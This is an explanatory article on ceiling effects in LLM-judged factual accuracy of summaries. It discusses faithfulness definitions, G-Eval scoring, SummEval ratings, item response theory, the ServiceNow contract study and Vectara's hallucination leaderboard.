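# Ceiling effects in LLM-judged factual accuracy of summaries

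## What factual accuracy means for a summary, and how a language model grades it

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to condense a text. Large language models do this fluently, but anyone who relies on their summaries wants to know how often they get facts wrong. Checking by hand is slow and expensive, so developers commonly prompt a second language model, called a judge, to grade the summaries.

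A judge's grades can be too close together to help choose between models. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes researchers who wanted to pick a model for production use. They had a judge grade eight candidates, including GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, on summaries of 445 contracts. On the hallucination score, where a high mark means little or no invented content, all eight averages rounded to 1.00. The best and worst averages differed by 0.00225, or one part in 445, so a single contract marked 0 instead of 1 would account for the gap.

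This kind of crowding at the top of a scale is a ceiling effect. Its causes are hard to discuss without knowing what the judge is supposed to grade and how its answer becomes a score.

### Accuracy measured against the source

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. The source is a short news item:

> On Tuesday the council voted 7-4 to delay repairs to the Mill Bridge until 2027. Mayor Ruiz, who had asked for the delay, said costs were up 12%. The bridge remains open to cars but closed to lorries. A petition against the delay drew 3,000 signatures.

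A system produces this summary:

> The council voted 7-4 to delay repairs to the Mill Bridge until 2027. Mayor Ruiz, who had asked for the delay, said costs were up 12%. The bridge remains open to cars and lorries, and a petition against the delay drew 3,000 signatures.

Only the lorries are wrong.

Faithfulness means that the source text supports everything in the summary. Researchers who write about the "factual accuracy" or "factual consistency" of summaries usually mean faithfulness, which differs from truth. Suppose an article reports that a council voted 7-4 to ban lorries from a bridge. If the reporter miscounted and the real vote was 8-3, a summary that gives the vote as 7-4 is false but still faithful. If the council lifted the ban the day after the article appeared, a summary that says lorries can use the bridge is correct, but it is unfaithful because it contradicts the article.

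*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency metrics by Or Honovich and colleagues, deliberately counts only the information in the input text and excludes outside knowledge. It does so because anyone can compare two texts, whereas judging whether a fact holds in the world depends on what the checker knows and believes. Other work uses a similar term for a different standard. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, tests measures of "factual correctness" on answers to general questions, where the standard is a gold answer instead of a source text.

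A hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source contradicts or does not support. The claim about the lorries contradicts the source. If the summary had added that the bridge dates from 1931, that would also be a hallucination, even if true, because the source offers no evidence for or against it. Fact-verification datasets often distinguish these two cases by labeling claims as supported, refuted, or not enough information. *TRUE* merges the last two labels and treats only supported text as consistent.

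A summary fails if the document does not support some of its facts, even if the document does not contradict them. People easily miss this. The human raters for *TrueTeacher* (2023), a project on training models to detect inconsistent summaries, were language-technology researchers with at least a year's experience of this task, but their instructions still spelled out the rule.

Leaving out a fact doesn't necessarily make a summary inaccurate. The Mill Bridge summary omits that the vote took place on a Tuesday, but this doesn't make anything in it false. Coverage is how much of the source's important content a summary keeps, and a summary can have very little coverage and no hallucinations, as in "The council voted to delay repairs." Some omissions are harder to judge. If the summary had read "The bridge remains open" without mentioning lorries, a rater would have to decide whether the omission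 made the statement misleading or only incomplete.

Support applies to single statements, but the goal of grading is usually a verdict on the whole summary. Under the strict rule, a summary counts as faithful only if the source supports every statement in it. *TRUE* applies this rule to several older datasets in which annotators had marked summaries sentence by sentence. Three annotators vote on each sentence, and the summary fails if any sentence fails.

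Longer summaries are more likely to fail this rule. If each statement independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a summary of five statements passes about 90% of the time and a summary of ten about 82%. The rule also gives the same label to a summary with one error as to a summary with six. *TRUE* defends yes-or-no labels because they suit the practical task of filtering out bad output and because text generators in 2022 were still at an early stage. It points out that machine translation adopted finer-grained error labels only after years of improvement had made the coarse ones insufficient.

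### From prompt to digit

In direct scoring, the judge gives a whole summary one number for one quality. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) contrasts direct scoring with pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two outputs. Other methods check a summary claim by claim, or score whether the source entails it. Direct scoring is simpler than any of these because it needs only a single prompt.

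*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt for faithfulness. It begins with the task, which is to rate a summary of a news article on one metric. It then defines the metric, "consistency", which has a scale of 1 to 5: a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails. After that, it lists the steps (find the main facts in the article, compare the summary with them, look for unsupported errors, assign a score). The article and the summary come next, followed by a form with one blank and an instruction to fill it with a single digit and give no reasons.

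This prompt leaves open what separates a 3 from a 4. A rubric fills the gap by describing each level. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, wrote one for consistency:

| Score | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing that the article fails to support |
| 4 | At most one small imprecision, short of a factual error |
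| 3 | One clear distortion or unsupported claim |
| 2 | Several such claims |
| 1 | Hallucinations throughout, or claims that directly contradict the article |

The strict rule would set its cutoff somewhere between 3 and 5, depending on how it treats imprecision. Below that cutoff, the direct score also measures how bad the failure is.

The model's reply is text, and a program has to turn it into a number. Fujinuma assigns the lowest mark on the scale if the program finds no usable score, and the highest mark if the number is too high. The digits used to label the scale also affect how closely the model's ratings match human ratings. Fujinuma had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rate the coherence of the same summaries on a five-point scale, once labelled 1 to 5 and once labelled 2 to 6. The rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they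 are unrelated, fell from 0.468 with the first set of labels to 0.313 with the second.

The best-known version of direct scoring is G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which is built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It has two distinctive parts. First, the language model writes its own list of evaluation steps from the task description and the definition of the quality being scored, and those steps go into the prompt for every summary. The second part addresses tied scores. Liu and colleagues had noticed that many summaries end up tied because one digit often dominates a judge's output and judges return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

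Their remedy uses information that the single digit throws away. Before a language model outputs a digit, it assigns a probability to each candidate. G-Eval takes the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 and computes the expected score:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Two summaries that would both get a plain 5 can get different scores when each possible score is weighted by its probability. If the judge puts probability 0.90 on 5, 0.08 on 4 and 0.02 on 3 for the first summary, its weighted score is 4.88. If the probabilities for the second are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, its score is 4.65. The lower score reflects the judge's greater uncertainty about the second summary.

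GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for the score 20 times and counting the answers. An average of 20 whole numbers can change only in steps of 0.05, so these scores are coarser than ones computed from the exact probabilities. Haldar and colleagues, working with open models, read the probabilities directly and rescale them so that the five digits sum to 1. They then round the expected score to the nearest whole number, so 4.88 and 4.65 both become 5 again. They describe the rounding as part of G-Eval's procedure, but the formula Liu and colleagues give has no rounding step.

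### SummEval and its fives

Researchers check a judge's scores by comparing them with human scores, often those from *SummEval*. To build it, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) took 100 random articles from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories, and gathered summaries of each from 16 systems published between 2017 and 2019, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build on each other), consistency, fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). Consistency means the same thing as faithfulness. A consistent summary contains "only statements that are entailed by the source document", a definition that is copied in judge prompts.

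Only the expert ratings are worth using. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores per summary and found a correlation close to zero between experts and crowd workers. The experts also revisited large disagreements in a second round, where they could see each other's scores.

All three experts gave one bad summary in this dataset a 1 for consistency. The source article is about Paul Merson, a newspaper and television pundit, mocking the Tottenham midfielder Andros Townsend for coming on with seven minutes left of a 0-0 draw. In the summary, Merson comes on instead, and Townsend then "scored the tottenham midfielder in the 89th minute", although the match had no goals. The summary ends by inviting readers to click for the latest Arsenal news.

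Low consistency marks are rare on SummEval. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 89% of the human consistency ratings are 5, the maximum. *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, and 81.6% of the 1,600 summaries meet that standard. *ReFeR* (2024) reports a similar number, with a little over 1,300 summaries scoring 5 for consistency. If the experts had given 5s independently, only about 70% of summaries would have received three of them, so the low marks must fall largely on the same summaries.

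LLM judges do not always reproduce this pattern. In the same comparison of human and machine ratings, Mistral-v3 gave 97% of summaries a 5 for consistency, while Gemini-Pro gave a 5 to only 18%. Gemini-Flash gave a 5 to 39%, and to 80% once the prompt contained four worked examples. The meaning of a 5 therefore depends on the judge and the prompt. The skew in the human ratings also makes lenient judges look better. *ReFeR* observes that small models that give nearly everything high marks can correlate better with the experts than larger models that follow the instructions more closely.

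G-Eval's finer-grained expected scores only slightly improve agreement with SummEval's consistency ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, they raised the rank correlation from 0.501 to 0.507. With GPT-3.5, the gain was larger, from 0.361 to 0.386.

In the results of Fabbri and colleagues, the human-written reference summaries that come with the news articles averaged 4.47 for consistency, lower than 14 of the 17 entries (16 systems and a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences). Many of the reference summaries contained links and teasers for other stories, which the experts treated as hallucinations because nothing in the article supported them.

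People compare averages like that 4.47 when they choose between systems. Each average is taken over all the summaries a system wrote. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) first averages SummEval's four qualities into one mark per summary, then averages those marks across summaries. Faithfulness makes up a quarter of that composite, so good grammar can offset hallucinations. Fabbri and colleagues average each quality separately. Their highest consistency average, 4.99, belongs to BanditSum, which builds its summaries from sentences in the article. Three experts each rated 100 of its summaries, so at most four of the 300 ratings can have been below 5.

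## What a ceiling effect is and how it shows in judge scores

Suppose people report their yearly income on a survey whose highest bracket is "$100,000 or more". A dentist who earns $110,000 and a banker who earns $2 million tick the same box. Both answers are correct, but nobody can tell from them who earns more. If the banker's income doubles next year, her answer will stay the same.

A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd at the top of a scale and no longer reflect differences above that point. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, tested how well common statistical methods work on such data. They emphasize that a ceiling makes the measure insensitive to changes in the quality it should measure, and that it also changes the shape of the score distribution, often reducing variation, which can mislead statistical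 tests.

A ceiling does not need a sharp cutoff like the one in the survey. On many bounded scales, the same improvement in quality earns fewer and fewer points toward the top. Šimkovic and Träuble describe this with functions that stretch a bounded scale into an unbounded one. One of their examples is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x), for a score x between 0 and 1. On that assumption, an improvement that doubles the odds has these effects:

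| Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Near the top of the scale, doubling the odds roughly halves the gap to a perfect score, but this raises a score of 0.99 only to about 0.995. A large enough sample can still detect that difference, whereas if a survey has a sharp cutoff, differences above it can't be detected however many people respond.

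Unlike income, faithfulness has a natural maximum. A summary in which the source supports every statement can't become any more faithful, so a top mark for that summary loses no information. The differences that matter are between systems, since one may write an unfaithful summary once in 20 attempts and another once in 1,000. A ceiling effect in judge scores means that systems with different error rates get practically the same average.

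### Why easy tests reveal little about strong candidates

Doctors screen for dementia with the MMSE, a short test scored out of 30. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* explains that healthy people may all score near 30, and that the test would need a wider range of questions to tell them apart.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, puts a number on this weakness. In a common version, the probability that a candidate answers a question correctly is

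P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The information that the answer provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). With a = 1, that comes to 0.25 for a candidate exactly at the question's level, 0.105 for one who is two units above it and 0.018 for one who is four units above it. The examiner would need about 14 times as many questions to measure the strongest of these candidates as precisely as the weakest. The reason is that a strong candidate's correct answer to an easy question was almost certain beforehand.

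*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a model of this kind to judges. The text being judged takes the place of the candidate, and the judge with its prompt takes the place of the question. Instead of a single difficulty, the model has a threshold for each mark, which is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving that mark or higher. If nearly every summary in the test is far above the threshold for a 5, nearly every summary gets a 5, and the marks give very little information about which system is better.

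### Leniency, restricted range and real success

A lenient judge gives higher marks than the summaries deserve. Leniency alone doesn't change a ranking. If three systems deserve averages of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4 and the judge adds a point to every mark, they get 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4, in the right order. But if they deserve 4.2, 4.5 and 4.8, the extra point pushes most marks to the maximum of 5, and the order is lost. Choi and colleagues therefore assess leniency separately from how broadly a judge distinguishes good texts from bad, since a judge may distinguish them about as broadly as human raters do and still be systematically lenient or strict.

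Whether a judge's scores cluster near the top of the scale depends partly on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen judges and two GPT-OSS judges scored the same mathematical solutions from 1 to 10. The Qwen scores were concentrated near 10, while the GPT-OSS scores were spread across much of the scale.

Restricted range means that the systems truly differ little. It can occur anywhere on a scale. Eight equally mediocre systems might all average 3.4, with plenty of room above them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows how much the choice of systems matters. A panel of nine judges marked chatbot answers from 42 systems on a 0-to-5 scale. Depending on the set of questions, differences between systems accounted for roughly 4% to 19% of the variation in marks. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three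 of the four sets. The judges and the rubric had stayed the same, so the drop came from comparing systems that were closer together. (Anand also uses the word "ceiling", but for a limit on how reliable one judge can be, however many questions it grades.)

The remaining possibility is that the systems make practically no errors and the near-perfect averages are right. A team that only needs a system above some standard of accuracy can then use the scores as they are, although the scores can't identify the best system.

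### Direct scores in the ServiceNow study

*Preserving What Matters*, the study that used the 445 contracts, provides the fullest documented case of crowding in judged faithfulness. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow found crowded scores on the contracts, then checked whether the same thing happened on other texts.

Their judge, GPT-4.1, gave each summary four marks (faithfulness, completeness, understandability and hallucination) and one or two sentences of explanation in a single reply. The hallucination mark corresponds to faithfulness as used here, since a 10 means that the source supports all claims. The mark named "faithfulness" also penalizes omissions, so it partly measures coverage.

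| Source texts | Models | Scale | Hallucination averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 445 contracts | 8 | 0 to 1 | all round to 1.00; spread 0.00225 |
| 235 screenshots from bug reports | 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.97 to 1.00; spread 0.025 |
| 6,440 scientific papers | 5 | 1 to 10 | 9.99 to 10.00 |
| 973 government reports | 5 | 1 to 10 | 9.97 to 10.00 |
| 8,565 patents | 5 | 1 to 10 | all round to 10.00 |
| Three screenshot collections in ten languages | 3 | 1 to 10 | 9.95 to 10.00 |

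Across the three public datasets (the papers, government reports and patents), no average was below 9.972. For the ten-language test, professional translators put the screenshot text and the judge's prompt into nine languages besides English. The test produced 90 averages, one for each combination of model, collection and language, all within 0.05 of each other.

The other scores varied more. On the contracts, average faithfulness scores spanned 0.057, while average completeness scores spanned 0.182, from 0.71 for GPT-4o to 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judge therefore took off points for missing content in the same replies in which it found almost nothing unsupported. GPT-4.1, which was also the judge, had the highest average faithfulness score on the contracts, 0.98, but two other models averaged 0.97, so this is weak evidence of favoritism at most.

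The judge could also give low hallucination marks. In another experiment, five models had to summarize a group of related documents in 100 words. Their average hallucination marks fell to between 3.6 and 7.0, from 9.97 or higher for single documents. The researchers read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and concluded that invention was not the main cause. The judge had compared each summary with a much longer reference text and often treated omitted details as unsupported claims. The marks were far below the ceiling and widely spread, but they mostly reflected how short the summaries were.

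*Preserving What Matters* provides limited evidence about faithfulness. The models it names date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer or different errors. All the direct scores come from one judge model and one prompt. Most importantly, nobody counted the errors in these summaries by hand. The paper closes by advising that when every model scores near the ceiling, "the task is probably not solved". The hallucination scores can't establish that, and the study's other measurements don't settle it. A claim-level check with the same judge also gave every model at least 0.95 on the contracts, and the metrics that show large differences between the models measure how much content a summary preserves. Elsewhere the paper says, more carefully and correctly, that compressed scores do not imply identical quality.

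### Signs of a ceiling

The simplest sign of a ceiling effect is a large share of scores at the maximum. Researchers who validate health questionnaires often say there is a ceiling effect when more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score. *The Swedish RAND-36* applies that rule to a general health survey and finds ceilings on four of its scales. On one, which covers emotional obstacles to everyday roles, 64.2% of people had the top score. In SummEval, 89% of the human consistency ratings are 5s, far above the 15% threshold.

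For faithfulness, a cutoff of 15% top marks is too strict to establish a ceiling effect, because a good system should produce many summaries that really are free of errors. A large share of top marks is still a reason to look further.

Published tables often omit this share and give only an average and a standard deviation, the typical distance of single scores from the average. When only these figures are available, *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* identifies a ceiling if the average plus one or two standard deviations reaches the maximum. This rule can flag averages that look unremarkable. In that study, ratings of a working relationship averaged 27.12 out of 35, only 1.32 standard deviations below the maximum.

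Tied pairs are more directly relevant to a choice between two systems. Suppose two systems summarize the same 445 texts, and 97% of one system's summaries and 95% of the other's get the top mark. If the marks are independent, both systems get the top mark on about 92% of the texts, and those texts contribute nothing to the ranking. The better system wins on about 22 of the remaining texts and loses on about 13. Tossing a fair coin 35 times gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so a test with 445 texts could easily fail to detect the two-percentage-point difference between the systems.

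The spread between systems also needs to be compared with sampling error, the amount by which an average would shift if the researchers had happened to pick other texts. Here the ends of the scale are helpful. An average very close to 10 leaves little room for variation, because most marks must be 10s. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, give the exact bound:

largest possible standard deviation = k × √(p × (1 − p))

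where k is the length of the scale (9 for marks from 1 to 10) and p is the position of the average between the bottom of the scale (0) and the top (1). Anyone can therefore work out the worst case from a published average.

*Preserving What Matters* reports a lowest average of 9.972 on its public datasets, for summaries of 973 government reports. Those summaries lost 27 points in total, which could come from three summaries with a mark of 1 or 27 summaries with a mark of 9. With three 1s, the standard error (the usual measure of sampling error) is about 0.016, and a model with a perfect 10 is 1.7 standard errors ahead, which could be luck. With 27 9s, the standard error is about 0.005 and the lead is more than five standard errors. The average is the same in both cases, so readers need the distribution of marks to tell whether the gap is real.

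Fünderich and colleagues conclude from their bound that a half-point difference can be easier to detect near the end of a scale than in the middle, since there is less noise. The usual warning about ceilings can still hold, because a given difference in quality changes the score by fewer points near the end. If quality follows the log-odds curve described earlier and marks are all-or-nothing, moving from an average of 0.50 to one of 0.99 shrinks a small difference in score about 25-fold but the noise only about fivefold, so detecting the difference takes about 25 times as many summaries.

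Scoring more summaries reduces only some kinds of error. A judge may score one system's style higher, and Anand points out that adding questions does not average out this bias, because the same judge grades all of them. With one judge and the usual number of questions, the smallest difference Anand could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Those figures come from chatbot answers with widely spread scores and do not apply directly to averages near the maximum, but they do show that a small standard error does not guarantee a correct ranking.

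### Three worlds with the same table

Even when scores show a clear ceiling, researchers can disagree about whether it hid a real difference. In 2008 Simone Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference between the groups. Schnall objected that many participants in both groups had given the maximum rating, which would have hidden any difference. As Šimkovic and Träuble recount, other researchers reanalyzed the data without the extreme ratings, with rank-based tests, and with a model designed for scores cut off at a limit, and still found no effect. One simulated the ceiling and found that the replication would still have had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting the original effect. The parties continued to disagree about how to demonstrate a ceiling's impact. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend studies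 that validate and calibrate the measure itself, because choosing a suitable analysis requires knowing how the ceiling works.

A hypothetical example shows what kind of outside knowledge would help in interpreting judge scores. A judge scores summaries by systems A, B and C from 1 to 5, and the averages are 4.97, 4.98 and 4.97. Three different situations could produce these averages.

In one world, all three systems are accurate. Each makes an error in about one summary out of 100, whatever it has to summarize.

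In another case, the judge misses most errors. Errors appear in 2% of A's summaries, 8% of B's and 15% of C's, but the judge gives nearly all the summaries a 5.

In the last case, the source texts are too easy. They are short news items with a few plain facts, and each system gets about 99 out of 100 right. On long reports with many similar names and figures, the same systems would have error rates of 2%, 8% and 15%.

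Careful human readers could tell these worlds apart by counting errors in two sets of summaries:

| World | Unfaithful summaries in the test | Unfaithful summaries of harder texts |
|---|---|---|
| All systems accurate | Few, about equal | Few, about equal |
| Judge blind | Clearly different between systems | Probably different too |
| Source texts too easy | Few, about equal | Clearly different between systems |

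An easier way to check the judge is to plant an error in a summary. If someone changes the vote in the Mill Bridge summary from 7-4 to 4-7 and the score stays at 5, the judge has missed that error. A lower score is weaker evidence about the judge, because planted errors may be easier to notice than the errors systems make. Missing a planted error also doesn't show that the judge's original scores were wrong, since the systems' summaries could all be accurate.

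Another option is to give the judge texts of a different quality. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) did this with translations and summaries in many languages. Three judges gave human-written reference texts average scores of 4.31 to 4.42 out of 5. For the output of real systems, the same judges' averages were 3.32 to 3.68, and the standard deviations rose from 0.61–0.72 to 1.03–1.41. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the high scores came from the choice of texts, not from an inability to tell good texts from bad ones. The result does show that these judges don't give every text a high score. But the scores were for overall quality, and a judge can lower them for clumsy language while missing a wrong number. The comparison also doesn't show whether the lower scores went to the texts that deserved them.

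The inference from equal scores to equal accuracy has these premises:

1. The systems have practically equal average scores.
2. If the systems made errors at different rates in these summaries, their average scores would differ noticeably.
3. If the systems make errors at equal rates on these texts, they will do so on the texts that users give them.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the systems are equally accurate on the test, and premise 3 extends this to actual use. Premise 2 fails in the case of the blind judge, and premise 3 fails in the case of the easy source texts. When all the systems are accurate, the premises and the conclusion hold. Premise 1 is true in all three cases, so studying the score table more closely does not help to identify which one applies. Premise 2 can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few summaries or a scale too coarse to register the errors.

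The contracts in the ServiceNow study ran to several thousand words of dense legal language, but they might still be easy to summarize faithfully, because a short summary can state a few plain facts (who signed, what for, until when) and leave out the difficult clauses. Premise 2 is less well supported. Without human error counts for those summaries, the near-identical averages are equally consistent with eight accurate models and with a judge that overlooks their mistakes.

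## Whether the summaries are really that accurate

The simplest explanation for near-perfect faithfulness scores is that the summaries are nearly perfect. This is plausible for short news articles, because a news story usually gives its main facts in the first few sentences, and a system that copies those sentences has little opportunity to get anything wrong. BanditSum, for example, copies sentences from the article, which is why SummEval's experts gave it a near-perfect average for consistency.

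Studies since 2023 also support this explanation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for it before arguing against it. Pu and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred summaries by language models to human-written ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, raters judged models' summaries of news articles to be about as good as new ones written by professional freelancers. Tam and colleagues found that models' summaries were more consistent with the source than human-written references.

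The summaries may still contain errors despite these findings. People who choose the better of two summaries may be rewarding fluency rather than accuracy. The reference summaries in news datasets are also a weak standard, since those in SummEval averaged only 4.47 out of 5 for consistency. A model could beat that average and still make a factual error in one summary out of 20.

Harder source texts can test whether the high scores depend on easy texts. If they do, errors should appear on the harder texts, and differences between models may appear too. The scores should stay high if the models are reliable in general.

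### Vectara's leaderboard before and after the new texts

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked language models on a public leaderboard using HHEM, a hallucination detector it sells. HHEM is a model trained to recognize whether a source supports a summary. It scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A language model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that count as hallucinated.

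The old version of Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/Daily Mail, which SummEval also draws on. Vectara calculated hallucination rates from the 831 documents that every model summarized. On August 12, 2025, the top five models had rates between 0.6% and 0.9%, a difference of two or three summaries. The top 25 were all below 2%, including GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (1.4%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (1.9%), which is more than two years older. The gap between GPT-5 and the leader, AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B, was only about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples.

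Only the strong models had similar rates. Falcon-7B-instruct, in last place, had a rate of 29.9%, so the detector did flag summaries of easy texts when a weaker model wrote them.

Vectara acknowledged that models had clustered at the top of its leaderboard and were becoming harder to tell apart. In November 2025 it launched a new version with more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. Vectara classifies about half of the articles as highly complex.

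Its example of a simple text is a first-person article about panic attacks. Its example of a complex one comes from a chip's technical manual and explains what the device reads from 16 pins when it starts. For example, pins 0 to 4 set the boot order, pins 5 to 7 are reserved, and pins 8 and 9 select an Ethernet mode. A summary that mixes up two of these groups is unfaithful but reads just as smoothly as a correct one.

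Rates generally rose, sharply for several leading models but only slightly for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite:

| Model | Old texts, August 2025 | New texts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3%, the lowest rate |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting | above 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

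On the old texts, gpt-oss-120b was half a percentage point ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which ranked 44th. On the new texts, gpt-oss-120b was more than 6.7 points behind. With over 7,700 articles, chance can't explain a gap of that size. The results look like the hypothetical case in which systems perform about equally well on easy texts and differ on hard ones.

Still, the prompt changed along with the texts, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Under the old prompt, models had to summarize the core information concisely, using only the passage. The new prompt also forbids inference and limits the summary to 20% of the original's length. Stricter instructions might reduce hallucinations. When Liu and colleagues replaced their detailed prompts with a single sentence, human-written summaries beat the models' on faithfulness in 74% of comparisons, up from 68%.

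The length of the summaries could have the opposite effect. A summary that is 20% as long as a long article is itself long. If each statement has a 99.5% chance of being supported by the source, going from five statements to 20 raises the chance of at least one hallucination from 2.5% to 9.5%. Hallucination rates could therefore rise about as much as they did for some models without any decline in accuracy per statement. Length may also have affected the old ranking, in which the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had a slightly lower rate than Claude Opus 4.1 (3.7% against 4.2%) but wrote shorter summaries, averaging 65 words against 107.

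The detector may also have changed. The August 2025 ranking used HHEM-2.1. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's directory entry from 2026, lists HHEM-2.3 as the current version. If the version changed at the launch, some of the increase could come from the newer detector flagging more summaries.

Any version of the detector will make some mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for developing another method. But false alarms probably don't explain all of the high rates. The detector flagged only 3.3% of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't be wrongly flagging a tenth of every model's faithful summaries. It might still raise more false alarms for models that paraphrase heavily or write longer summaries.

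Comparisons within the new version are not affected by the changes in prompt and detector. Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles. These differences are better evidence than the before-and-after comparison that difficulty matters, although the detector may be less reliable on complex text.

Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations remain common. Its announcement ends by offering readers the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations. The company also keeps the new articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking the detector's results.

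### Current models against human writers

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* doesn't depend on Vectara's detector and includes human ratings. Liu and colleagues had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5) summarize texts from five datasets:

- Chinese web novels
- scientific papers, to be explained to a general audience
- groups of news articles about the same event
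- recorded conference talks
- EU legislation in 24 languages

Each text also had a human-written summary. For 1,820 of the texts, three crowd workers rated all six summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. Raters had to pass a qualification test, which 167 of the 787 people who attempted it did.

The human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but raters preferred GPT's and Claude's on coherence. This supports the suspicion that a single overall preference can hide a difference in faithfulness.

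The models might have seen the published human summaries during training, so the researchers also commissioned 120 new ones from writers who were not allowed to use AI. The human lead in faithfulness was slightly larger with the new summaries, at 0.32 to 0.45 points across the five datasets, compared with 0.29 to 0.38 with the published summaries of the same texts.

In a small case study, researchers gave each model an unpublished paper they had written, asked for an abstract of 100 to 200 words, and counted the errors. The five abstracts contained eight errors, with at least one in each, so all five fail under the strict rule. Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Gemini got the name of a fact-checking method wrong. One technical paper can't establish an error rate, but these results show that leading models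 from early 2026 still made plain factual errors in short summaries.

Liu and colleagues also applied four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and check each one. Human-written summaries scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But these methods used evidence from the web as well as from the source, so a true statement could pass even if the source didn't support it.

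When the researchers repeated the checks with the source as the only evidence, human-written summaries still led by 0.063 to 0.065 on four datasets, but on the scientific papers they trailed the models' average by 0.052. The researchers explain that people who write about science for a general audience often add accurate background that isn't in the paper. They consider it unfair to penalize this. But if faithfulness means support from the source, the models' summaries were more faithful on that dataset by this measure. The human raters had favored the human-written summaries there, so they may not have counted accurate background as an error.

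The source-only scores are more useful for comparison than for estimating accuracy. Even the human-written summaries scored 0.69 to 0.85, so either 15% to 31% of their claims were unsupported, or the checks rejected many claims that the source supports.

### Whether the judges could tell the models apart

The same five models also served as judges. When Liu and colleagues excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries, the human-written summaries scored 0.34 to 0.53 points higher on faithfulness than the models' summaries. Language models therefore don't always produce a ceiling effect when they grade faithfulness.

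Harder texts may be one reason. The researchers divided the scientific papers into three groups by length. The human lead in judged faithfulness was 0.26 points for the shortest papers, 0.35 for the middle group and 0.57 for the longest. The judges and instructions were the same throughout.

The grading format may be another reason. Each judge saw all six summaries in one prompt and had to rank them as well as score them. Ranking may lead a judge to detect or exaggerate differences that wouldn't affect its scores if it graded each summary alone. The study didn't compare the two formats, so it can't show how much of the separation came from the texts.

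For a team choosing a model, the differences between models matter most. The first two columns of figures below show how far each model's faithfulness marks fell short of those for human-written summaries. The last column averages the source-only claim scores over the five datasets.

| Model | Gap, own marks excluded | Gap, own marks included | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.767 |
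| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.754 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.748 |

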